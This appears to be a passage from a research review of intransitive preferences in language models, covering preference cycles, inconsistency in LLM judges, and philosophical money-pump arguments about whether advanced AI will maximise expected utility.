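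The gains were small or absent on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the language models had close to one ranking on those tasks, but they counted more than one for five of the seven models on jokes and at least two for four of the seven on populations. The procedure can evidently find extra rankings that barely improve its predictions. They also compared the mixture only with single rankings. A statistical model with uneven noise, or one in which the weight of each attribute depends on the pair, might have predicted the choices just as well.

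Some of the excess intransitivity occurs where the procedure found only one ranking. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B has an effective number of rankings of 1.00 and a typical excess of 7.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 14B has almost the same excess on the moral dilemmas, 7.8 points, with an effective number of 4.89. The mixture of rankings doesn't capture what produces OLMo's cycles. They may be too firm for any mixture to produce, as cycles from shifting attributes can be.

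The highest counts are also the least reliable. Chawla and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data and report that it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. The tests they describe used one, two, three and five rankings, so the claim about four seems to be an interpolation. Recovery also failed when most answers were random or when there were many similar rankings. The counts of 4.89 and 4.86 are close to the procedure's maximum of five, which could mean that these models have more than five rankings or that a mixture of rankings is the wrong description.

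Wasson and colleagues tested more directly whether models' choices come from a mixture of rankings, and only 13 of their 60 sets of choices fitted one. But their test is very strict. A set passes only if some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven moral principles produces the model's exact choice probabilities. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 99.9% of the time, and A over C 99% of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce these figures, although the choices almost always follow the order A, B, C. We don't know how many of the 47 failures were this slight. The models also answered without reasoning first, unlike some of those that Chawla and colleagues tested.

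Part of the disagreement may arise because Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled across all eight versions of each question. Wasson and colleagues point out that averaging can make choices fit a mixture of rankings when they didn't before, but can never make them stop fitting one. Some of the rankings may therefore belong to different wordings or orders. For instance, two of the four wordings tell the model to act as a comedian, and it could rank jokes one way under those and another way under the others. Fitting the mixture to each version separately would test this.

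Song and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings described nine of their ten Llama models better than a single majority ranking did. But random answers would give the same result, because they easily fit a mixture of rankings and only barely fit a single majority ranking.

So far, the only evidence that the fitted rankings exist comes from the choices. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for them in the text that reasoning models write before answering, or in the models' internal activity. For example, if a ranking that protects high-status people is real, the reasoning before some choices should mention status, and those choices should fit that ranking across many pairs.

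Nobody has tested whether shifting attributes explain the cycles in these data, although the moral dilemmas suit such a test. GPT-OSS 20B's cycle might arise if occupation decides the choice between the athlete and the executive, while age decides the choice between the athlete and the old woman. Researchers could vary one attribute at a time and see whether age matters more when the pedestrians have the same occupation.

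### Goldstein's argument that cycles are unavoidable

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models are bound to have intransitive preferences, because choosing the likeliest words is a different task from choosing the best option. His argument has three premises:

1. A language model computes probabilities for the next word, and its answers depend only on these. It either gives the most likely answer or draws one at random.
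2. In an ideally rational model, these probabilities respect meaning. The probability of "yes" to a question must equal the probability of "no" to its negation. Likewise, the answers to "A or B?", "B or C?" and "A or C?" must all reflect one set of probabilities for the possible rankings of A, B and C.
3. The model is uncertain, so it spreads its probability over several rankings.

To show how a cycle follows, Goldstein gives the ranking ABC a probability of 0.4, and BCA, CAB and CBA 0.2 each. A is above B in ABC and CAB, so the model answers "A" with probability 0.6 when comparing A and B. The probability is also 0.6 that it chooses B over C, since B is above C in ABC and BCA, and that it chooses C over A, since C is above A in every ranking except ABC. A model that gives its most likely answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

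Goldstein considers two ways a model could avoid cycles. It could violate the second premise by working out its choice between A and C from its answers on the other two pairs, or violate the third by being certain of one ranking. He thinks training discourages both. People's writing is mostly consistent in meaning but varied in opinion, so a model that predicts it accurately will also be mostly consistent in meaning and varied in opinion. Developers also often penalise extreme predictions during training.

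But the premises don't guarantee a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies all three, yet its most likely answers always form a ranking. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, for example, it gives every ranking some probability, and the most likely ranking only 49%. If we chose the probabilities of the six rankings at random, with every combination equally likely, only one in 16 combinations would give a cycle. Cycles become more likely with more options, but they also depend on how the rankings disagree. Goldstein himself says that the extent of the problem depends on whether a model's uncertainty is confined to rankings that largely agree.

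Some pairs of rankings never produce cycles when answers are drawn at random, although Goldstein claims that any two will. If the rankings are ABC and BAC, for example, the model always chooses both A and B over C, so no cycle is possible. Most other pairs will sometimes produce one. But anyone whose choices are partly random will also sometimes produce cycles, so such cycles aren't specific to next-word prediction.

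Most models in use have gone through further training that rewards the answers developers want. This weakens the third premise, which depends on models being trained to predict varied human text. When developers reward one answer instead, training no longer preserves some probability for other answers just because people often write them. The way a model computes probabilities allows it to give 99.99% to the higher-ranked option in every pair. Goldstein calls further training irrelevant because such models still choose words by their probabilities, but this supports only the first premise.

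Results from models with further training are mixed, which suggests that this training can either reduce or increase intransitivity. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, GPT-5.2's majority choices formed a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. The only base model that Ajayi and colleagues tested had by far the lowest share of monotone curves. But among the Llama models that Song and colleagues tested, only those with further training clearly violated transitivity. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity, but substantially fewer in models that reasoned for longer.

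Goldstein also accepts that a model can avoid cycles within one conversation, because its earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. If it has already chosen A over B and B over C, the natural continuation is to choose A over C. Its ranking may depend on which questions came first, and a new conversation can produce a different ranking. His argument is best read as a reason to expect cycles across separate conversations in models trained only to predict text.

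### What each cause would mean for repair

If cycles come from noise around a single ranking, the model doesn't need retraining. A developer can set the temperature to 0, or ask each question several times and take the majority answer.

When a model's answers reflect several rankings, setting the temperature to 0 can make cycles more frequent. In Goldstein's example, a model that samples its answers at random forms the cycle in that direction 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time, but at temperature 0 it does so every time. The remedy is to train the model on one ranking or to state in the prompt whose standards it should use.

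Choosing one ranking means discarding others that people may hold for good reasons. Wasson and colleagues cite a proposal by Haas and colleagues that a model with many different users should hold several sets of moral commitments at once. But Wasson and colleagues think a single ranking, applied consistently, may be better for high-stakes decisions governed by a protocol.

Asking again will not remove a cycle that comes from shifting attributes, because the model will make the same choices. A developer could instead have the model score each option separately and then choose the one with the higher score. This makes the choices transitive by construction, but the model must weigh every attribute the same way in every comparison. That isn't always an improvement. In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit points out that research in biology and cognitive science has found rational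 violations of transitivity.

When a model produces cycles because its knowledge is partial, it needs better information, such as a table of city populations. Training for consistency alone could do harm. If it moved all of DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to its main ranking, the cycles involving Denver would disappear, but the model would always rank Denver 41st, when it is the 19th largest city.

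## Inconsistency in models that grade other models

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade other models' answers. A leaderboard may rank systems by the judge's choices, and a training run may use them to decide which of two answers to reinforce. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, its choices don't identify a best answer. The ranking or training signal then depends on which pairs the judge happened to compare.

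### How the baseline can decide the ranking

Comparing every system with every other takes many comparisons, so some leaderboards compare each system only with a fixed baseline and rank the systems by how often they beat it. Suppose a judge prefers X's answers to Y's, Y's to Z's, and Z's to X's, each 60% of the time. The table shows each system's win rate against each possible baseline, with a system's win rate against itself set at 50%.

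| Baseline | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 40% | 60% | Z, X, Y |
| Y | 60% | 50% | 40% | X, Y, Z |
| Z | 40% | 60% | 50% | Y, Z, X |

When three systems form a cycle, each comes first under one baseline and last under another. Changing the baseline can also change the order without a cycle. If X beats Y 55% of the time, Y beats Z 70% and X beats Z 60%, X ranks first by majority choice, but a leaderboard with Z as the baseline puts Y first. These win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity but not the weak version.

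Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such effects in AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses GPT-4-Turbo as its baseline. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair of 20 systems, then made 20 rankings, each with a different system as the baseline. Only 20% of the systems had the same position in every ranking. This test is strict, because if two neighbours swap places in a single ranking, both count as having moved. But even when only two rankings were compared, an average of just 61% of systems kept their position.

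The overall win rates contained no cycles, so uneven margins explain why the baseline mattered. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. A cycle appeared when Xu and colleagues used one randomly chosen order per comparison instead of averaging over both orders.

### Closeness and position bias

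Cycles were more common on individual instructions. Xu and colleagues took three systems at a time and had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. They averaged the judge's probabilities, counted anything from 47.5% to 52.5% as a tie, and measured how often the three results broke transitivity. Of the 27 possible outcomes, 14 break transitivity, but only two of those are preference cycles. The other 12 involve ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. The table gives the rates with and without the rule for ties. Without it, almost every violation is a cycle.

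| Quality of the three systems | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One ahead, two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close, one behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo's violations were most common when all three systems were close in quality. Noise around a single ranking would produce the same pattern.

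GPT-3.5-Turbo's high rates of intransitivity come almost entirely from ties. On more than 96% of instructions, it changed at least one choice when the two answers swapped places, and averaging over both orders turns such choices into near-ties. It produced few cycles, but Xu and colleagues suspect this is because other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, led to a consistent ranking that had little to do with quality.

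A second measure takes the size of each win rate into account. If a judge favours A over C 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that it will favour A over B 73% of the time. The measure compares such predictions with the actual rates and is zero if they match. GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14, and again did worst when all three systems were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26 throughout.

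Position bias accounts for much of the intransitivity. When GPT-4-Turbo compared three systems of similar quality, its judgments didn't depend on the order of the answers for 217 instructions, and they were intransitive for only one of these. They were intransitive for 67 of the other 588 instructions. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, but for these three systems that conclusion rests on a single instruction. The comparison also doesn't isolate position bias, because order matters most when two answers are close in quality.

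For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging judgments over both orders of the two answers reduced transitivity violations by 17% to 44% compared with picking one order at random. Asking it to reason first made its choices depend less on order, but raised the number of instructions with violations among closely matched systems from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist of criteria lowered that number only from 68 to 64.

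### What a full tournament changes

Xu and colleagues propose replacing the baseline with a round-robin tournament, in which every system is compared with every other, and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They checked the new ranking against Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. After a correction for answer length, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%.

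The 20 systems make 190 pairs. The AlpacaEval ranking disagreed with the human ranking on 17 of them, and the tournament ranking disagreed on 13. Four pairs changed order between AlpacaEval and the tournament, and all four then matched the human ranking. Thirteen systems kept their positions. Qwen1.5 72B moved the most, falling from seventh to ninth, behind Claude 3 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4.

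The length correction made a much bigger difference. Without it, AlpacaEval's ranking differed from the human ranking on 35 pairs. The judge's bias toward long answers, which is transitive, therefore distorted the leaderboard more than its intransitivity did.

A full tournament among 20 systems takes 190 matchups instead of 19. Xu and colleagues also tested a version with fewer matchups, which pairs each new system mainly with those closest to it in the current ranking. This version needs about five matchups to add a system to a list of 20, and it agreed with the human ranking nearly as well as the full tournament did. Neither version removes cycles from the judge's choices. In the example of X, Y and Z, the Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same score.

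### How common cycles are

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, report higher rates for long answers to open-ended questions. Their dataset contains 1.3 million human choices between two such answers. They also checked how often each of three judges made choices that formed a cycle among three answers to the same question. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. They don't report how many cases they could test, so we can't tell how precise these rates are.

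Jahan and colleagues' way of counting may make the rates look high. They treat a case as untestable if, for example, B beats both A and C, because the last comparison then cannot complete a cycle. If they left out every case in which B won or lost both of its comparisons, and the labels A, B and C were unrelated to quality, only about a third of the transitive cases would remain. A judge that answered at random would then produce cycles in 50% of the counted cases instead of 25%, and the three rates would correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all cases.

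GPT-4o, the judge with the fewest cycles, was hardly better than the others at predicting people's choices. It matched them 69.4% of the time, compared with 68.4% for Llama 4 and 68.3% for Gemini 2.5. A weighted sum of nine qualities of each answer, such as coherence and completeness, cannot produce cycles, and it also matched people's choices 68.3% of the time.

Average rates can also hide a few very bad cases. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one. For one document, Mistral Small produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples. Random choices would average 14 cycles, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20, so the model's choices showed almost no consistent ranking.

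Gupta and Kumar then removed the cycles by reversing as few choices as possible. This didn't consistently bring the judges' rankings closer to people's. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) suggests this is because the comparisons that contribute most to measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the ranking.

Intransitive preferences are more worrying when a model ranks people than when a leaderboard averages over hundreds of instructions. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested models on setting priorities for homelessness services and emergency care. If the choices contain many cycles, a person's rank depends on how the software resolves them. A low cycle count doesn't rule out arbitrary results, because a judge that drew a new ranking at random for each run would never produce a cycle within a run. In these tests, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's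 rankings changed least from run to run.

### Judgments with and without a right answer

Whether a cycle shows that a judge has made a mistake depends on the question. If the judge must say which of two answers follows more formatting instructions, the correct results form a ranking, possibly with ties, so at least one choice in any cycle must be wrong.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind, using instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Some pairs of answers followed all the instructions equally well and differed only in style. The four judges called these pairs a tie only 2.4% to 7.3% of the time, although the prompt offered that option. When they scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time.

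On open-ended questions, rewriting the losing answer in a more confident, wordy or flattering style reversed about 35% of pairwise choices, but only 9% of the results based on scoring each answer separately. Separate scoring also avoids cycles, though it may miss small differences in quality.

Other judgments have no single right answer because they combine several qualities. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models by majority vote among three measures at a time, drawn from a set that included accuracy, running time and length of output, and found widespread cycles. A judge that combined accuracy, clarity and brevity by majority vote could produce a cycle without misjudging any of those qualities. Someone would then have to decide how much each quality counts or accept that the answers are tied. *BlitzRank* (2026), a method for ranking documents, gives all the items in a cycle the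 same rank.

### Checking one rule or fifty-seven

Judges also check whether answers break written rules, and they can disagree when a rule is ambiguous. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of them, different judges disagreed in more than half of the scenarios.

A single judge can also disagree with itself, depending on how many rules it checks at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judges 500 exchanges between users and AI models, along with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges checked each rule separately and also checked the whole set at once. An answer that breaks one rule breaks the set, so the two methods should agree:

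verdict on the whole set = highest verdict on any single rule,

where "yes, it breaks the rule" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0.

Six AI judges often reached different verdicts when they checked rules one at a time than when they checked them together. In one exchange, an AI model told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules together. Across the six judges, the two methods disagreed in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules and 40% to 80% with the full set.

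Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, almost always towards leniency in the full set. The judges' reading of the individual rules had changed, not how they combined their verdicts. When they had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones.

Inconsistency grows with the number of rules partly because errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly report at least one in 2% of scenarios with two rules and 44% with 57. The separate checks may also be too strict. Some of the largest shifts were on rules such as "Be warm" and "Be creative", and a judge that checks only for warmth may flag a good answer, whereas courts read each provision of a law in light of the rest. But the problem extends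 beyond rules of style. Even when Liao and colleagues required the full check to catch only violations of the 20 highest-ranking rules, every judge was inconsistent in at least 20% of scenarios.

They tried several remedies:

- Prompting: making the judge go through every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for two. Stating which rules take priority had the same mixed effect.
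- Training: they rewarded Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on the whole set matched the one implied by its original separate checks. Inconsistency on new scenarios fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules.
- Rewriting the rules: one AI agent revised the rules while another searched for scenarios that were still ambiguous. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios consistent, and made 4.0% inconsistent. Both added rules about priorities and exemptions.

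*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) used similar training for judges that score several criteria at once, and improved consistency across datasets and model families.

This kind of training treats the separate checks as the standard, although they may be the ones that are wrong. Liao and colleagues say that training the separate checks to match the full one would be equally valid. Rewriting the rules instead lets people read the new priorities and decide whether they agree.

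## The money-pump argument and what it assumes

When a judge's choices form a cycle, its ranking depends on which comparisons someone happened to make. Cyclic preferences could do more damage in an agent that trades, because other people choose which trades to offer it. Since the 1950s, philosophers and economists have argued that an exploiter could repeatedly charge such an agent for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with. They disagree about whether this makes the preferences irrational, and writers on AI safety disagree about whether the argument helps predict what advanced AI will be like.

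### The simple pump

The first example dates from 1955. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it as the story of an academic and three contracts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The academic chooses the more prestigious of two neighbouring ranks because the difference in pay is small, so A ≻ B and B ≻ C. But C pays $1,000 more than A, which outweighs the difference in prestige, so C ≻ A. Tversky's employer compared test scores and experience in much the same way.

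The academic starts with contract A, and a corrupt dean charges $20 for each change.

| Trade | Why the academic accepts | Contract afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | $1,000 more pay | C | $20 |
| C for B | A higher rank for $500 less | B | $40 |
| B for A | A higher rank for $500 less | A | $60 |

The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

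The argument needs only one payment, so philosophers usually make the first two trades free. If A− is contract A minus $20, the academic's preferences are A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and also C ≻ A−. Three trades then lead from A to C to B to A−, which is worse than A in one respect and better in none.

### Seeing the trades coming

An obvious objection is that the academic should see where the offers lead and stop accepting them. Defenders of the argument accept that the academic must know about all the offers in advance, because anyone can lose money to a person with better information, whatever their preferences.

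An agent that knows the offers can use backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last choice, takes that as given when it considers the choice before, and so on back to the start. For the simple pump with one payment, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. At the third offer, B for A−, the academic would accept, because A− ≻ B.
2. At the second offer, C for B, accepting would therefore lead to A−, while refusing would leave the academic with C. Since C ≻ A−, the academic would refuse.
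3. At the first offer, A for C, accepting would therefore lead to C and refusing to A. Since C ≻ A, the academic accepts.

The academic becomes an assistant professor, turns down the next offer and pays nothing.

In 1997, Wlodek Rabinowicz found a money pump that works against agents who use backward induction. This changed his mind, as he had been one of many philosophers who concluded that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes the pump, which has three rounds and a persistent exploiter who repeats any refused offer in the next round. What the agent ends up with depends only on how many trades it makes: A after none, C after one, B after two and A− after three.

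In the last round the agent accepts whatever trade is offered, since each trade leads to something it prefers. In the second round it foresees this, so it knows that accepting means making one more trade in total than refusing. It prefers the result of the extra trade, so it accepts. In the first round, by the same reasoning, accepting leads to three trades and A−, while refusing leads to two trades and B. It prefers A− to B, so it makes all three trades and ends up paying for what it already had.

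A weak point in this reasoning is that the agent, to decide on its first move, has to predict that it would still choose rationally in the next two rounds after a refusal. But according to backward induction the refusal would be irrational, and an agent that had just made one irrational choice would have reason to expect another.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers and stopping as soon as the agent accepts one. The agent starts with A. The table is easiest to read from the bottom row up.

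| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay $20 and keep A | A− | B | Accept, since A− ≻ B |
| Second: A for B | B | C | Accept, since B ≻ C |
| Third: A for C | C | A | Accept, since C ≻ A |

The academic hands over $20 at once and leaves with the same contract, although three refusals would have kept it for free.

The proof needs no assumption about what an agent would do after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. An agent that refused it would still be rational, and would still trust itself to be rational, when it faced the second offer. If refusing the second offer were rational too, the agent would go on to take C at the third. But it prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and the agent would take B. Since it prefers A− to B, refusing the first offer can't be rational either.

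Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend this pump to cycles of any length and losses of any size. To take a million dollars, the exploiter first offers A for $1,000,000.02, then B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, and so on down to C for one cent. If a one-cent difference in price never reverses a preference between neighbours in the cycle, the agent takes the first offer. This requires a lot of the agent, which must believe that the exploiter is ready to make more than 100 million further offers and must still rank the three options in the same cycle when each costs a million dollars.

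### A price for every preference

Even the pump with one payment works only under certain conditions. The agent's preferences have to stay the same throughout, and it has to know which offers are coming. The argument also makes four assumptions that critics have disputed:

- Every strict preference is worth some payment.
- At each choice, the agent considers only what it can still get, and ignores what it turned down earlier.
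- The agent cannot commit itself to a plan in advance.
- The descriptions of the options are fine enough to include everything the agent cares about.

Without the first assumption, an agent could go round its cycle forever and lose nothing, because it would trade only when the trade was free. Gustafsson defends the assumption by arguing that anyone who prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin, so a small enough payment will not reverse the preference. If the margin is worth less than the smallest coin, he suggests, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of a payment instead. The agent then loses money only some of the time, but the exploiter still risks nothing.

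This assumption matters for the cycles that researchers find in language models. A forced choice records which option a model picks but not what it would give up for that option. If a model chooses the coffee machine over the bicycle 60% of the time, charging a few dollars for the coffee machine might be enough to make it choose the bicycle most of the time, which would break the cycle.

### Keeping to a plan

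The second and third assumptions are closely connected, because an agent that can keep to a plan lets its past decisions guide its present ones. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice. A resolute agent looks at every outcome it could reach, picks one, and carries out the steps that lead to it. The academic could decide at the start to refuse all three offers and so keep contract A and the $20.

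The difficulty is that at the third offer the academic has to turn down C despite preferring it to A. Gustafsson considers several explanations of how a rational agent could do this and rejects them all. Simply acting against the preference is irrational, since the preference is supposed to hold all things considered. If adopting the plan changes the preference, the academic escapes by giving up the cyclic preferences, which is what rationality requires according to the argument. If the plan instead makes it impossible to accept C, then binding oneself in this way is an extra option at the start, and the exploiter can design a case in which that option isn't worth taking. Finally, the academic might care about sticking to plans or about not being exploited. Gustafsson regards this as a concern with sunk costs, because the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply by the third offer.

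A less demanding policy is to avoid any move that could lead to an outcome one would never choose from the full menu. This rules out paying the dean $20 at the first offer, because the academic would never choose A− when A is available. Gustafsson answers with a pump that uses a lottery. Suppose the academic holds a ticket that gives an equal chance of contracts A, B and C, and has cyclic preferences strong enough to pay $40 for each preferred swap. The dean offers to leave the academic alone for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer, for $40, the contract the academic prefers to the one drawn: C in place of A, A in place of B, or B in place of C.

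The academic would accept any of these swaps, so refusing the dean's first offer leads to an equal chance of each contract with $40 less. Paying the dean to go away at once gives the same chances with only $20 less. The academic would never pick either result from the full menu, so the policy doesn't help, and paying is the better move.

Rabinowicz thinks resolute choice is possible and stops the pump, as long as the agent can pick an acceptable option from the whole set. Some agents with cyclic preferences can do this. For example, an agent whose cycle comes from majority voting among several criteria may regard all the options as equally good when they are offered together. Others find every option unacceptable because another one beats it, so they have no outcome to plan for.

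But Rabinowicz also thinks that resoluteness is a good trait, not a requirement of rationality. He compares the agent to a couple with shared savings who start with x. The wife ranks y first, x second and z third, while her husband prefers z to y. An exploiter can charge the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife again to swap z for x. The couple has then paid three times to get back to x, although neither partner has cyclic preferences or has made a foolish choice. Rabinowicz sees a single person's choices at different times in a similar way, since each can be rational even if together they lead to a loss.

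The comparison is imperfect because the husband and wife want different things. Gustafsson makes this point about a similar comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players end up worse off because each pursues their own interest. The agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout, so one would expect its earlier and later choices to fit together.

Whether a machine can commit to a plan may matter more than whether doing so is rational. A developer could build an agent that forms a plan at the start and always carries it out. If its plan were to refuse all three offers, it would keep its cyclic preferences, its contract and its $20. The exploiter would earn nothing, though a philosopher might call the third refusal irrational.

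### Paying for the journey

The fourth assumption is that an option counts as the same option whatever else the academic could have had. The academic might prefer A− to B in general but prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A for free". If the options are described this way, the academic can refuse to pay the dean without going against any preference.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences are about which city to be in, they form a cycle and have cost the traveller $150. But if they are about whole journeys, the traveller may like going in a circle and have paid $150 for a trip they wanted.

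Ngo argues that preferences about whole histories are common and reasonable. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world in any single year might not show whether this had happened. He also points out that nobody returns to exactly the same state. A traveller comes back older and with new memories, so even preferences about states need not form a cycle. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had used, though he stood by the broad argument.

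Gustafsson replies that if we may redescribe options without limit, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. He therefore proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. In his view it is irrational to care, for its own sake, whether one could have had A for free, so "A− when I could have kept A" is just A−. This restriction saves the argument, but it adds a claim about what a rational agent may care about, and the argument was supposed to be only about whether preferences are consistent. We also cannot use it to predict what a machine will in fact care about.

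We can often find out which description fits by offering the traveller a choice at the outset between the whole round trip for $150 and staying in San Francisco. A traveller who values the journey will take the trip. One who cares only about which city they end up in will stay, because both options end in San Francisco and staying saves $150.

### Irrational, costly, or absent from advanced AI

Writers on the subject often conflate three conclusions that need different evidence: that cyclic preferences are irrational, that they are costly, and that advanced AI will not have them.

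Gustafsson argues that cyclic preferences are irrational, and says explicitly that he is not trying to show that they are likely to have bad effects. He assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, and that whether someone's preferences are rational can't depend on the situations they happen to face. So if a set of preferences would force someone into an irrational choice in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. How rare money pumps are therefore makes no difference to his argument.

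Rabinowicz doubts even the first conclusion, because some perfectly sensible attitudes are also exploitable. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a brainwashing will leave them believing a certain hypothesis to degree 1/2, when the evidence at that point would justify 3/4. A bookmaker can exploit this person with bets that look fair at the time of each sale:

- Today the bookmaker sells a bet for $1 that pays $5 if the brainwashing happens.
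- Today the bookmaker also sells, for $15, a bet that pays $20 if the hypothesis is true, with a full refund if the brainwashing doesn't happen.
- If the brainwashing happens, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for $10, which by then seems a fair price.

Without the brainwashing, the person loses the $1 and gets the $15 back. With it, they gain $4 on the first bet and lose $5 on the second. They lose $1 either way, and if the bookmaker is persistent and adds a small reward to each bet, they lose even if they foresee what will happen. Yet it would be odd to call them irrational for expecting a brainwashing they have good reason to expect. Cyclic preferences may also be well founded if the options differ in several respects. Rabinowicz concludes that a critic has to show what is wrong with them by other means.

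The second conclusion, that cycles are costly, depends on whether anyone is in a position to make the right offers. The third also requires that training or competition remove whatever is costly. Levine's survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) argues cautiously that agents with intransitive preferences will pay to go round their cycles, so over time competition may select for agents that we can describe as maximising something.

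### What the theorems say

Levine introduces this argument with what he calls a coherence theorem, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries and assumes four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the weighted average that Mazeika and colleagues used in their test with lotteries.

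Critics of the label "coherence theorem" point out that this result doesn't mention trades, prices or losses. It covers only agents that satisfy the axioms. To show that violating an axiom leads to losses, one needs a money-pump argument for that axiom, and such arguments rest on assumptions that may be false. Another result, the complete class theorem, does concern losses. Roughly, it shows that a policy maximises expected utility if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all the rest. But the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, so it can't be a reason to expect them.

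Defenders reply that money pumps, together with the complete class theorem, supply the missing step from avoiding losses to maximising utility. One pump causes losses for agents with cyclic preferences, and another does so for agents with incomplete preferences. Defenders add that what matters is whether an agent throws away things it values, not whether a utility function can represent its preferences. They ask critics to describe a capable but incoherent agent that avoids such losses.

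The combined argument is only as strong as the pumps. The pump against cycles doesn't establish transitivity, because an agent that prefers A to B and B to C might have a preferential gap between A and C, which violates transitivity without creating a cycle. Gustafsson has a further argument for full transitivity, but it relies on completeness, and critics dispute the pump against incomplete preferences. Much of the dispute is about the word "theorem", but predictions depend on whether the pumps' assumptions are true of the AI systems that developers will build.

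### Whether AI will avoid exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the prediction that AI systems at least as capable as people will act as if they maximise expected utility. He traces it to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, though he notes that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. The argument needs three premises, and Bales rejects all of them:

- Exploitability: an agent that breaks any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that leads to a certain loss.
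- Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The exploitability argument fails because nobody has a money pump for continuity. Suppose an AI assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of such suffering, and the same penny to remove a risk of 0.01% or less. The AI gets something for its penny, so it doesn't face a certain loss, though paying may look unwise. Bales also mentions Elliott Thornley's view that no money pump for completeness works for AI, but Bales suspects that one does.

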